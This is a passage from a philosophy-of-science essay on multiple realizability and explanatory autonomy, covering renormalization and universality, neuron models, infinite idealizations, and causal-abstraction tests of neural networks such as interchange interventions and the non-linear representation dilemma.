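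Kim argues that pain is in the same position. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. If this is true because of how human brains are wired, and Martians feel pain through completely different wiring, then the human data give us no reason to expect such pains to make Martians anxious. Kim supports this with a *causal inheritance principle*: each instance of pain has the same causal powers as the physical state that realizes it on that occasion. Denying this would mean accepting higher-level causal powers with no lower-level source.

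Fodor then faces a dilemma. If the realizers are similar enough to obey the same laws, they seem to form a physical kind, and psychology can reduce to the science of that kind. If they are as different as Fodor claims, "pain" supports no general laws, and psychology splits into separate psychologies of humans, reptiles and Martians, each reducible to its own physiology. The same worry applies to neural networks. If ten models answer "Mary" through ten unrelated mechanisms, we may learn nothing about the other nine by studying how one handles unusual sentences.

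The physics of critical points suggests that the second half of the dilemma is too strong. Xenon and methane have quite different molecules, yet after seeing Guggenheim's eight fluids fall on one curve, a physicist could reasonably have expected a ninth simple fluid to do the same. This doesn't violate the causal inheritance principle, since each fluid behaves as it does because of its own molecules. But two things can differ in most of their causal powers and still agree reliably in one. Kim could answer that the fluids must then share a physical property, which is the first half of the dilemma. They do, but the expectation was already reasonable before the renormalization group showed that dimension and symmetry were enough. Afterwards physicists could also say where it would fail, as it does for the exponent of superfluid helium.

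### Explaining multiple realizability

In *Autonomy of Theories*, Batterman (2017) seeks to explain multiple realizability, which Putnam and Fodor used as a premise. He asks how systems that differ radically on a small scale can behave almost identically on a large one. His main examples are continuum theories such as fluid mechanics, which describes a fluid as a smooth substance without molecules and still predicts its behaviour extremely well.

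Flow through a pipe illustrates the puzzle. When a liquid flows slowly and steadily through a narrow pipe of radius r and length L, the volume passing per second is πr⁴Δp/(8ηL), where Δp is the pressure difference between the ends and η is the liquid's viscosity. Doubling the radius multiplies the flow by 16, whether the liquid is water or olive oil. The liquid's molecules affect the flow only through η, which an engineer can measure without knowing that molecules exist.

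This is a high degree of *autonomy*, the extent to which a higher-level account holds and explains without its lower-level details. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, complains that philosophers often treat autonomy as all or nothing. The pipe formula has limits, since it fails for liquids like paint, whose viscosity depends on how fast they flow.

Batterman argues that a standard reduction of the continuum theory to a molecular one doesn't answer the question about autonomy. Separate derivations for water and olive oil wouldn't explain why the two agree, just as separate accounts of two rainbows wouldn't explain why the rainbows do. Sober's derivation has the same gap, because it only joins separate laws with "or". According to BJPS Review of Books' *Robert W Batterman, A Middle Way*, Batterman's later book uses variables at a scale between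 the molecules and the whole system to explain why the other details are irrelevant.

Franklin (2019) thinks this doesn't count against reductionism. He agrees that multiple realization needs a special kind of explanation, but argues that the explanation can still be reductive. His example is electrical conductors, and the elementary physics of conduction shows how this could work. Electrons carry the current in a copper wire, while in salt water sodium and chloride ions carry it by drifting in opposite directions. In both, an electric field pushes the charges and collisions slow them down, so they settle at an average speed proportional to the field. If there are n carriers per unit volume, each with charge q and speed μE in a field E, they carry a current of n|q|μE through each unit of area. If there are several kinds of carrier, their currents add. The current is therefore proportional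 to the field in both materials, and the identity of the carriers matters only through n, q and μ.

This explanation is entirely about the parts of the conductor and how they move, but it also explains the similarity between copper and salt water, which two unrelated calculations would not. Batterman denies that renormalization explanations work by identifying properties the systems have in common, an approach that Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, calls the commonality strategy. In the conductor case, at least, the same derivation identifies the common property and shows that the other differences don't matter.

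Batterman seems right that the agreement between systems is a separate fact to explain, and Franklin seems right that lower-level theory can explain it. An engineer designing a pipe has good reason to ignore molecules, but molecular physics may still be able to explain why the engineer can ignore them.

### Two cases from neuroscience

Few systems outside physics have a theory as powerful as the renormalization group. Two cases from neuroscience show how much it matters whether researchers have a derivation or only many examples.

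In a lobster's stomach, a small circuit of neurons drives muscles that filter food. Three groups of neurons fire in turn, repeating the cycle about once a second. *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated a simplified version with three model cells. Each cell came in five or six versions with different mixtures of ion channels, the pores that let current through its membrane. Each connection between cells could have one of several strengths, including zero. Prinz and her colleagues ran every combination, just over 20 million circuits. About a fifth produced a rhythm of the right general form, and about 450,000, or 2% of the total, also matched the timing of real lobsters' rhythms. Some of these circuits had almost identical rhythms even though their channels and connection strengths were very different.

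The search showed that many different circuits can produce this rhythm in the model, but not why they can. Michael Fisher saw the same gap in using a computer to solve the equations for every material.

In the search, 98% of the combinations failed, so it also didn't show that the parameters are irrelevant. A physicist can change an irrelevant parameter of a magnet near its critical point on its own without changing the exponent. In the lobster circuit, strengthening one connection may ruin the rhythm unless another parameter changes to compensate. A parameter can therefore matter a great deal in each circuit even though no particular value of it is necessary, so multiple realizability doesn't imply that the details don't matter.

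Circuits that produce the same rhythm can also respond differently to a disturbance. When Marder's laboratory warmed the corresponding circuit in crabs, the rhythm kept its form over a wide range of temperatures, then broke down at the extremes in ways that varied from animal to animal. To explain why one crab's rhythm failed in a particular way, a researcher needs to know about that crab's channels and connections. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a similar case.

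Ross's earlier paper, *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015), discusses a case in which mathematicians did have a derivation. Some neurons, called class I, begin firing very slowly when their input current passes a threshold, and fire faster as the current rises. Neurons with quite different ion channels behave in this way, and detailed models of them contain different equations. But the models have something in common. As the current reaches the threshold, the neuron's resting state merges with a nearby unstable state and both vanish, leaving a closed loop of states that the neuron goes round repeatedly. Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed that, near the threshold, a change of variables turns any such model into the same *canonical model*:

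dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, and the neuron fires each time θ passes π. The parameter r is proportional to the input current minus the threshold current. When r is negative, θ settles at a resting value. When r is positive, θ keeps going round, and each cycle takes π/√r. The firing rate is therefore proportional to the square root of the excess current, so four times the excess gives twice the rate. The ion channels determine the threshold and the units of r and time, but near the threshold they don't affect the form of this relationship.

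Ross compares the neurons' shared firing pattern to Batterman's universal behaviours. The comparison is good because the derivation shows what the neurons must have in common and why their other differences don't affect the pattern. The derivation also supports predictions about class I neurons that nobody has yet studied, while the lobster search can't do this for circuits outside its 20 million.

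The canonical model leaves out the threshold's value and becomes inaccurate when the current is far above the threshold. It also doesn't explain why a particular neuron is class I. In a standard model of crab axons, removing one potassium current makes firing start abruptly at a high rate, so the neuron is no longer class I. To find out whether a drug will have this effect, a pharmacologist has to study the channels.

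### Can a researcher ignore the implementation?

Psychologists have sometimes concluded from multiple realizability that if the mind is like software, they needn't study the hardware. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that this doesn't follow. They accept that multiple realizability gives psychology *ontological autonomy*, since a type of mental state that occurs in many physical forms can't be identical to one type of brain state. But they deny that it gives psychology *methodological autonomy*, the freedom to discover how the mind works without looking at brains or networks.

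They illustrate the difference with chess, which people can play with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. The material is irrelevant to someone who knows the rules and wants to study strategy. But for an observer who has to work out the rules by watching, the matching size and shape of the front-row pieces is a good clue that they move in the same way. The clue is useful to someone watching an ordinary set, even though coconuts might not provide it. Cognitive scientists are in the observer's position, because they have to work out the rules of the mind without being told them.

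The point is more pressing for deep learning because programmers who build a chess program write in the rules, whereas people who train a neural network choose its design and data, and training finds a procedure that they may not know. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks might at best be "mere" implementations of the symbolic procedures psychologists already studied, and so of no interest to psychological theory. McGrath and Russin reply that this confuses two senses of "implementation". An implementation of chess has to follow a complete set of rules fixed in advance, so we can't learn anything new about the rules from it. Psychological concepts such as compositionality (building the meaning of a phrase from its parts) are much less precise, so if a language model turns out to have a form of compositionality, studying its internals may show that linguists were wrong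 about what compositionality involves.

The same mistake can be made in reverse. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that since neuroscience has helped psychologists, mental states can't be multiply realized. McGrath and Russin accept the evidence but reject the conclusion, because a function can have many realizations and still be easiest to discover by examining one of them.

Their argument is about evidence and doesn't settle whether the details belong in the finished explanation. Sober makes a related distinction between the reasons for accepting a theory and the choice of which accepted facts to cite in an explanation. For example, Wang and colleagues identified the remove-the-duplicate procedure by tracing individual attention heads, but could then state it without mentioning the heads.

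## Do explanations from limits really do without the details?

Critics have challenged nearly every point of Batterman's account of why physicists can leave out molecular detail. The most basic objection is that his explanations take the number of particles to infinity, but real kettles and magnets have a finite number.

### A magnet that jumps

Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter from the statistics of its particles, seems to imply that water never boils. Physicists represent boiling, like any phase transition, as a point where a system's free energy (a quantity from which they calculate its density or magnetization) stops being a smooth function. Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, explain why a finite system has no such point. Its free energy comes from the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, one for each state the system could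 be in. Each exponential is smooth, so any finite sum of them is smooth, as is its logarithm. Lars Onsager derived a phase transition for the two-dimensional Ising model in 1944 by letting the number of spins go to infinity.

A toy magnet shows what happens on the way there. Suppose that it has N spins and is so cold that they all point the same way, so the whole magnet is either up or down. Let h be the strength of an external field, measured as the energy of one spin in the field divided by the thermal energy. The probabilities of up and down are then proportional to e^(Nh) and e^(−Nh), and the average magnetization per spin is

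m = (e^(Nh) − e^(−Nh)) / (e^(Nh) + e^(−Nh)) = tanh(Nh)

In a weak field of h = 0.01, m is 0.10 for 10 spins, 0.76 for 100 and almost exactly 1 for 1,000. For every finite N, the curve passes smoothly through zero, with a slope of N. In the limit, the curve becomes a step, with m equal to −1 for any negative field, however weak, and +1 for any positive one. This is a *singular limit*, because the infinite magnet has a jump that no finite magnet has.

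Batterman once took such jumps literally. Butterfield's *Less is Different* (2011) quotes him writing in 2005 of "real singularities in the physical system", and in 2010 that "no de-idealizing story is possible even in principle". Butterfield also reports that by 2010 Batterman called his earlier talk of physical singularities sloppy and preferred to speak of a qualitative change in the system.

Butterfield thinks the mystery comes from asking only whether the curve jumps. It jumps in the infinite limit but not for any finite magnet, so larger finite magnets never seem to get any closer. But the curve does get closer to a step as the magnet grows. In the toy magnet, m is within 1% of the step whenever the field is stronger than about 2.65/N. With 1,000 spins, that means fields above 0.0026. With 10²³ spins, the curve departs from the step only in fields far too weak to measure. Butterfield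 therefore justifies the infinite limit on ordinary grounds, as convenient mathematics that is accurate enough.

Menon and Callender agree, and point out that physicists make the same idealization elsewhere without anyone finding it mysterious. Doubling the size of a system only approximately doubles its energy, because particles at the surface have fewer neighbours. The surface grows as the square of the system's width and the volume as the cube, so in a box ten times as wide the relative error is ten times smaller. The rule is exact only for an infinite system, but the shrinking error explains why it works for a bucket of water.

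They also doubt that the jumps occur in nature. When a vapour condenses, droplets form at random. Small ones shrink because forming a surface takes energy, while any droplet above a critical size grows and spreads the liquid through the vessel. The same process occurs in simulations of a finite Ising model when the field changes sign. The sudden change on a textbook graph of pressure against volume comes from leaving out these fluctuations.

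For some systems, the infinite limit isn't available. Clusters of sodium atoms change from a solid-like to a liquid-like state although they are far too small for the limit to describe them, and systems held together by gravity may have no well-defined limit. Physicists have proposed definitions of a phase transition that cover such cases. Under one definition, a transition occurs where adding energy to an isolated system *lowers* its temperature over some range, which can happen in a finite system.

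An infinite system can also describe large finite ones badly. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes the limit of a property from the property of a limiting system. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But its shape approaches an infinite cylinder, for which the ratio is 2. Using the cylinder's ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give an error of about 15%. The mismatch can be much worse in mechanics. An infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start moving spontaneously, violating the conservation of energy, although no finite chain can. Norton advises taking the limits of the properties without assuming that an infinite system has them.

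### Does universality need infinity?

Batterman has a stronger case when it comes to explaining universality. Menon and Callender set out this case carefully, although they reject his view of single systems. We can explain one magnet's curve by showing that it is close to the infinite magnet's. But universality is about a whole class of systems, and physicists explain it by the fixed points of the renormalization group, which only an infinite system can reach.

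This shows that the explanation has to mention fixed points, but not that any system has to reach one. A fixed point is a feature of the coarse-graining procedure, and systems that start near it get closer in their irrelevant parameters at every round, including the first. Take a three-dimensional magnet with a correlation length of 1,000 grid spacings. With blocks three spins wide, a physicist can coarse-grain it about six times before the correlation length falls to roughly one spacing. In the Ising class, the slowest-fading irrelevant parameter shrinks to about 40% of its value in each round, so about 0.4% is left after six rounds. Two magnets that differed in this parameter now have nearly the same Hamiltonian, and the same calculation covers every magnet in the class. Norton likewise argues that the renormalization group's results on phase transitions are approximations, and that no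 infinite system is involved.

The limit also helps physicists describe how finite systems differ from it. In the toy magnet, N and h enter only as a product, so 10 spins in a field of 0.1 have the same magnetization as 1,000 spins in a field of 0.001. The curves for all sizes coincide when plotted against Nh. Physicists call this kind of relationship *finite-size scaling*. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, use it together with the renormalization group to define what counts as a "large" finite system, and argue that phase transitions in such systems are incipient singularities. Palacios similarly concludes that infinite idealizations are useful but dispensable, because the limit is an approximation whose error physicists can control.

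Butterfield concedes to Batterman that a strictly sudden transition follows from the theory only in the limit, so a physicist who refused to take the limit couldn't derive it. But he adds that a weaker version, the very steep curve, appears at finite N and is the one that exists in nature. In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton suggests that people argue past each other here because "level" can refer to the contrast between molecules and thermodynamics or to the contrast between few components and many. Ten spins don't have a phase transition in any useful sense and 10²³ spins do, but a theory of 10²³ spins is still a theory of spins.

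Batterman seems right that nobody could explain universality by working through finite systems one at a time. His critics also seem right that the explanation applies to finite systems, with an error we can estimate. The estimate matters in practice. For example, theorists who study neural networks by letting their layers become infinitely wide still have to show how close a real network is to that limit.

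### Rays inside the wave theory

Batterman also argues that a fundamental theory can lack the concepts that an explanation needs. One of his examples is the rainbow. In the ray theory of light, the rays leaving a raindrop bunch together at one angle, where the brightness should be infinite. The wave theory predicts high but finite brightness there, with fainter bows inside the main one. To derive this pattern from the wave theory, physicists use an approximation for wavelengths much shorter than the width of the drop, and they build it around the rays. The explanation therefore seems to use concepts from the ray theory, even though the wave theory is more fundamental and has replaced it.

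Belot (2005), in *Whose Devil?*, objects that the explanations in Batterman's examples borrow nothing from the older theory. He argues that the older theory's mathematics can be defined within the fundamental theory's mathematics, and that only the fundamental theory's mathematics needs a physical interpretation. For example, rays are the lines at right angles to the wavefronts, so someone who knew only the wave theory could define and use them without believing that light consists of rays.

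Batterman replied, in *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil? Which Details?"* (2004), that fundamental theories are still sometimes inadequate for explanation and need help from what he calls "theories emeritus". He is partly right, because knowing about rays can help a physicist find the explanation. One can define endlessly many sets of lines from a wave, and a physicist who had never heard of rays might not think to single out the rays. But once someone has found the explanation, every step follows from the wave theory, including how the pattern depends on the drops. If the drops are eight times as wide, the faint bows lie four times closer together.

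### What does a lattice gas explain?

Batterman and Rice's claim about minimal models doesn't depend on infinity. They hold that the lattice gas explains how water flows because physicists can show that the details it gets wrong don't matter. They also require answers to three questions: why the shared features are necessary for the flow, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different fluids share those features.

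Lange first objects to Batterman and Rice that if the lattice gas explains water because both belong to one universality class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well, yet scientists don't explain simplified models by messy real fluids. McKenna, defending Batterman and Rice in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, answers that neither explains the other. What needs explaining is the pattern that water, oil and the lattice gas share, and the demonstration that they belong to one class explains it. This removes the problem, but it means, as McKenna accepts, that a minimal model such as the lattice gas explains nothing in isolation.

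Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice rely on a common feature after all, since all members of a universality class go to the same fixed point. McKenna doesn't mind calling this a common feature, but denies that it specifies what a model has to get right, which is what Batterman and Rice's opponents want common features to do. That seems fair, since knowing that a model must go to the right fixed point doesn't help someone decide whether a lattice gas needs four directions of motion or six. By this stage, though, the two sides hardly disagree about the physics, only about which part of it should count as the explanation.

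The disagreement about the three questions is more substantial. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, agrees with Lange that common features can explain without being explained themselves. In his example, apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. We can explain this without knowing why colour has no effect on rolling, or why apples and bowling balls are both round, which may have no interesting answer. If every fact in an explanation had to be explained first, no explanation would ever be finished.

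Povich also doubts that the renormalization group could answer the questions by itself. It can show that a detail is irrelevant without showing why. For example, the cerebellum seems to be irrelevant to consciousness even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but knowing this doesn't explain why. (He admits that the line between showing that a detail is irrelevant and showing why is blurry for the lattice gas.) Coarse-graining also doesn't explain why a liquid crystal has a preferred direction while water doesn't. To explain that, one has to look at the particular substance, and many liquid crystals have rod-shaped molecules that tend to line up.

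McKenna answers that without the demonstration we couldn't tell whether the match between the lattice gas and water was a coincidence, or how far to trust it. The failure of the early square-grid lattice gases shows that this danger is real. That is a reason to want the demonstration before accepting an explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation must contain the demonstration.

Povich himself thinks an explanation shows what the outcome depends on, and so what would have happened if things had been different. The dependence needn't be causal. Ronald Fisher's argument about sex ratios, for instance, also implies that if raising a son took twice the resources of raising a daughter, there would be two daughters for every son. On this view the renormalization group is a method for discovering which features matter, and it leads to ordinary explanations of this kind.

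Rolling balls suggest that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A ball that rolls without slipping down a slope of angle θ accelerates at g sin θ/(1 + k), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k depends only on how the ball's mass is spread between its centre and its surface. For a solid ball k is 2/5, and for a thin hollow one it is 2/3. The solid ball accelerates at 71% of g sin θ and the hollow one at 60%, whatever their sizes and weights, because mass and radius cancel in the derivation. Colour does not appear in it at all. The same ordinary mechanics therefore shows both what the acceleration depends on and why the other properties make no difference. Povich is right that this case needs no separate account of irrelevance, but Batterman and Rice are also right that saying only "they are all round" would leave out something worth knowing. It would also mislead anyone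 who wanted to predict which ball reaches the bottom first.

### Who chooses the blocks?

Perhaps the details disappear only because the investigator discards them. To use the renormalization group, the investigator must choose how to group the parts of a system into blocks, what scale to start at (the *cutoff*), which variables to keep and which small terms to drop. The microscopic physics doesn't determine these choices. Different blocking schemes give different sequences of Hamiltonians, and whether a parameter counts as relevant depends on which fixed point the investigator is considering. Universality may therefore hold across different materials but not across different procedures. If so, the "natural" large-scale description partly reflects the interests of whoever chose the procedure.

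Entropy seems to support this worry. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists count the microscopic states compatible with its temperature and volume. In classical physics positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists have to divide them into cells before counting. The size of the cells is arbitrary, but smaller cells give a larger entropy.

But physicists mostly use *differences* in entropy. Changing the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy of every state with the same number of molecules, so the constant cancels when we subtract. If an ideal gas of N molecules doubles its volume at constant temperature, its entropy rises by Nk ln 2 (k is Boltzmann's constant), whatever the cell size. Physicists use this difference, not the entropy of either state alone, to predict how much heat the gas absorbs.

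The same is true of critical exponents. In the two-dimensional Ising model, each round multiplies the magnetization by about 1.09 for blocks two spins wide and 1.147 for blocks three spins wide. The distance from the critical temperature doubles in the first case and triples in the second, so the exponent is 1/8 in both. In harder problems, where physicists have to drop terms, the answers do vary with the scheme, and the amount of variation is a rough guide to the error.

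Some coarse-graining schemes erase the pattern they are meant to help explain. In some magnets, neighbouring spins prefer to point in opposite directions, so at low temperatures they form a chequerboard of ups and downs. If a physicist replaces each two-by-two block with its majority spin, every block is a tie, so the block spins are random and the chequerboard is lost. With three-by-three blocks, each block has five spins of one kind and four of the other, and the majority alternates from block to block, which preserves the chequerboard. Someone who wants to know when the pattern appears can use the second scheme but not the first. Adding up the spins in two-by-two blocks, however, preserves the magnet's total magnetization.

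We therefore have to say what a coarse description should predict before we can ask whether it is a good one. Norton makes a similar point about idealizations: a clay brick is a good stand-in for a wooden block if we are interested in stacking, but a bad one if we are interested in floating. People with different interests will reasonably choose to predict different things and so keep different variables, but their interests don't determine whether the predictions are correct.

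These objections leave room for a more modest claim than Batterman's strongest ones. Physicists can sometimes show that particular details change a particular quantity by no more than a stated amount, over a stated range of conditions. This doesn't make the quantity independent of all lower-level facts. The calculation for magnets, for example, assumes short-range forces, and forces that fall off slowly enough with distance change the exponent. Outside the stated range the details may matter again, as they do for the toy magnet in a field weaker than about 1/N. Still, such a demonstration is reason enough for a physicist to ignore whether a simple fluid is xenon or methane when working out its exponent.

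## How can one test whether lower-level detail matters?

In Sober's smoking example, the type of carcinogen would be conditionally irrelevant if both types carried the same risk. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, generalized this idea into a condition for leaving out lower-level detail. Researchers can check a very similar condition in a neural network by replacing the activations from one input with those from another.

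### Fixing the higher level and varying the rest

Let E be the outcome we want to explain, L the lower-level variables, and U a much smaller set of higher-level variables. For a gas, L could be the position and momentum of every molecule (six numbers each), U the temperature and volume, and E the pressure. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, counts L as irrelevant to E, conditional on U, if three things are true:

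- Some interventions on L change E.
- Some interventions on U change E.
- Once an intervention has set U to a value u, further interventions on L that are compatible with u leave E unchanged.

If E(u, l) is the outcome when interventions set U to u and L to l, the last requirement is that E(u, l) = E(u, l′) for every u and all l and l′ compatible with u.

A gas comes very close to meeting this condition. At a given temperature and volume, the molecules can move in an enormous number of ways, and nearly all of them give the same pressure. The exceptions include every molecule moving exactly parallel to the floor, so that for a moment none presses on it.

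Total cholesterol is a standard example of a higher-level variable that fails because the lower-level detail matters. Someone's total can go up because they have more LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, or more HDL cholesterol, which doesn't. Setting the total to 200 therefore has no definite effect on the heart. The colour of a rolling ball fails for a simpler reason. It doesn't affect the ball's acceleration, so there is no influence for a higher-level variable to account for.

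Multiple realizability doesn't establish that lower-level detail is irrelevant, as the lobster circuits showed. In *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), Woodward gives the example of an everyday psychology that is true of both human brains and silicon Martian ones, but only when their wiring and chemistry are exactly right. We would need to know the biology of both species to predict when the psychology was about to stop being true of them.

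Whether L is irrelevant also depends on E. Given the voltage across a neuron's membrane, the electric fields around the membrane's individual atoms make little difference to the shape of the neuron's electrical pulse. But to explain what happens in the neuron's branches, researchers use models that divide the cell into as many as 1,000 compartments. So we can't call a theory autonomous without saying which facts it is supposed to explain.

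Autonomy also comes in degrees. Woodward treats complete irrelevance as a limiting case and suggests several ways to relax it. L might be irrelevant for almost all of its values, or for those likely to occur in practice, or U might account for most, but not all, of the variation in E that L accounts for.

He claims less for higher-level explanations than Putnam did. If L is conditionally irrelevant, we *may* explain E by U without losing anything, but it doesn't follow that an explanation by L would be worse. Sober could accept this weaker claim.

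The definition provides no way of finding U. The renormalization group provides one for some problems in physics, and Woodward leaves open whether other methods could do so elsewhere. Researchers studying neural networks usually start by guessing U.

### Swapping activations

Neural networks are unusually easy to test in this way, because a researcher can record every activation and set any of them to any value. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this access to test whether a simple algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network. This means that there is a mapping from the network to the algorithm under which interventions on the two have matching effects. Their method goes as follows:

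1. Propose an algorithm with explicit intermediate variables.
2. Choose which of the network's activations correspond to each variable.
3. Run the network on a *source* input and record the activations for one variable. Then run it on a *base* input, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

The replacement is called an *interchange intervention*, or swap. Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we put this value of S into the algorithm's run on the base input, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12, which isn't the right answer for either input. If we have found the activations that play the role of S in the network, replacing them with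 their values from the source run should make the network output 12 too.

One swap isn't enough, though. The table shows what the network would output if the swapped activations carried other quantities, both for the original source and for a source with a different last digit.

| What the swapped activations carry | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
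| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| b alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

With the original source, activations that carried b + c would also give 12, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The second source separates these two hypotheses. With three digits there are 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network matches the algorithm on all of them, and also on the swaps for c, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

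Swaps are closely related to Woodward's condition. The sources (4, 5, 6), (5, 4, 0) and (0, 9, 2) all have S = 9, but they will usually produce different activations. If all three give 12 when swapped into the base input, the differences between those activations don't matter to the output once S is fixed. However, this tests only activations that the network produces for some input, whereas Woodward's definition covers every value of L compatible with U. An algorithm could pass every swap and still predict badly what happens when someone sets the activations outside their normal range.

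The swap also gives better evidence than a *probe*, a small model that researchers train to read a variable off the activations. A probe might read a + b from activations that the rest of the network ignores. In that case, swapping those activations would leave the output at 6.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Real networks rarely match the algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the proportion of pairs on which the two agree, called *interchange intervention accuracy*. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, and a lower score measures how close it comes to being one.

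This gives us a number for the degree of autonomy, but it can be misleading. If the output is yes or no, random guessing already scores about 50%. A score of 90% on the adding network could mean that occasional errors are scattered over all inputs, or that the algorithm always fails on one kind of sum. In the second case, the algorithm would explain most sums very well but wouldn't explain the rest. Researchers also usually test only a random sample of pairs. If 1,000 random swaps all succeed, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and any failures might be concentrated in the rare cases they care about.

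Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Their proposed algorithm compares the two sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the hardest test examples right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the algorithm. A network with an older design got 46% right, and swaps showed no such structure in it. The swaps therefore helped explain why the BERT network did better.

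The variables in an algorithm often don't correspond to particular neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this with a method called distributed alignment search. The method rotates the activations, describing them along new axes that are weighted combinations of neurons, and adjusts the rotation until swapping values along a few of these axes has the predicted effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. Researchers couldn't find sets of neurons that corresponded to these variables, but they found the variables after rotating the activations.

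### Eighty-five circuits for one function

More than one algorithm might pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this with networks so small that they could try nearly every explanation. They trained one network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

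They first searched for circuits by testing every possible part of the network and keeping those that still computed XOR on their own. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

One circuit can have many readings, depending on how we interpret its activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 0.7.

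Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and using swaps to look for neurons that carried its variables. There are many ways to compute XOR. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or one can check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The researchers listed 56 formulas for XOR but tried only two candidate algorithms on this network. Both passed every swap, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 ways.

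The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

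These counts make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. XOR has only four possible inputs, so apart from noise there are 16 ordered pairs to swap between, compared with a million for the adding network. This makes the XOR test much easier to pass by luck. The XOR network also has only six hidden neurons, so most of its 85 circuits must overlap heavily.

Many of these explanations conflict only if we read too much into them. Even if 85 parts of a network can each compute XOR by themselves, it doesn't follow that the intact network relies on any particular one. To find that out, a researcher has to intervene on the intact network, including on the neurons that a proposed circuit leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria of this kind, which would require researchers to justify what an explanation omits.

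They doubt that a preference for simple explanations would be enough, since one extra neuron is hardly a reason to reject a circuit. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each helps to predict or control the network. That seems reasonable for predicting ordinary outputs, but it is riskier for removing a behaviour, because disabling one working circuit may leave another in place.

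### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic difficulty. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping from activations to an algorithm's variables to be as simple as a rotation. They proved that if *any* reversible mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer could be set to produce any output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps.

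Roughly, this is because the activations at any layer identify the input completely if different inputs always produce different activations. An unrestricted mapping can therefore act like a lookup table. It identifies the base and source inputs from their activations, looks up what the algorithm would output after the swap, and sets activations that make the network output the same thing. The network then passes every test because the mapping has done the computing.

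Sutter and colleagues tested whether this problem arises in practice, using language models. They used the Mary task, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording whether the giver was the first or the second person named. They trained a small reversible neural network as the mapping. Swap accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

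Rotations gave more sensible results. In the largest model, with 410 million weights, they scored badly at first and improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this into a rigorous argument for rotations. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

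The flexible mappings worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them with names that hadn't appeared in training. The mappings had apparently learned about particular names instead of finding something in the model that represented the order of any two names.

Researchers can guard against this with little effort by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is evidence about the mapping, not about what the network has learned.

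### Which mappings should count?

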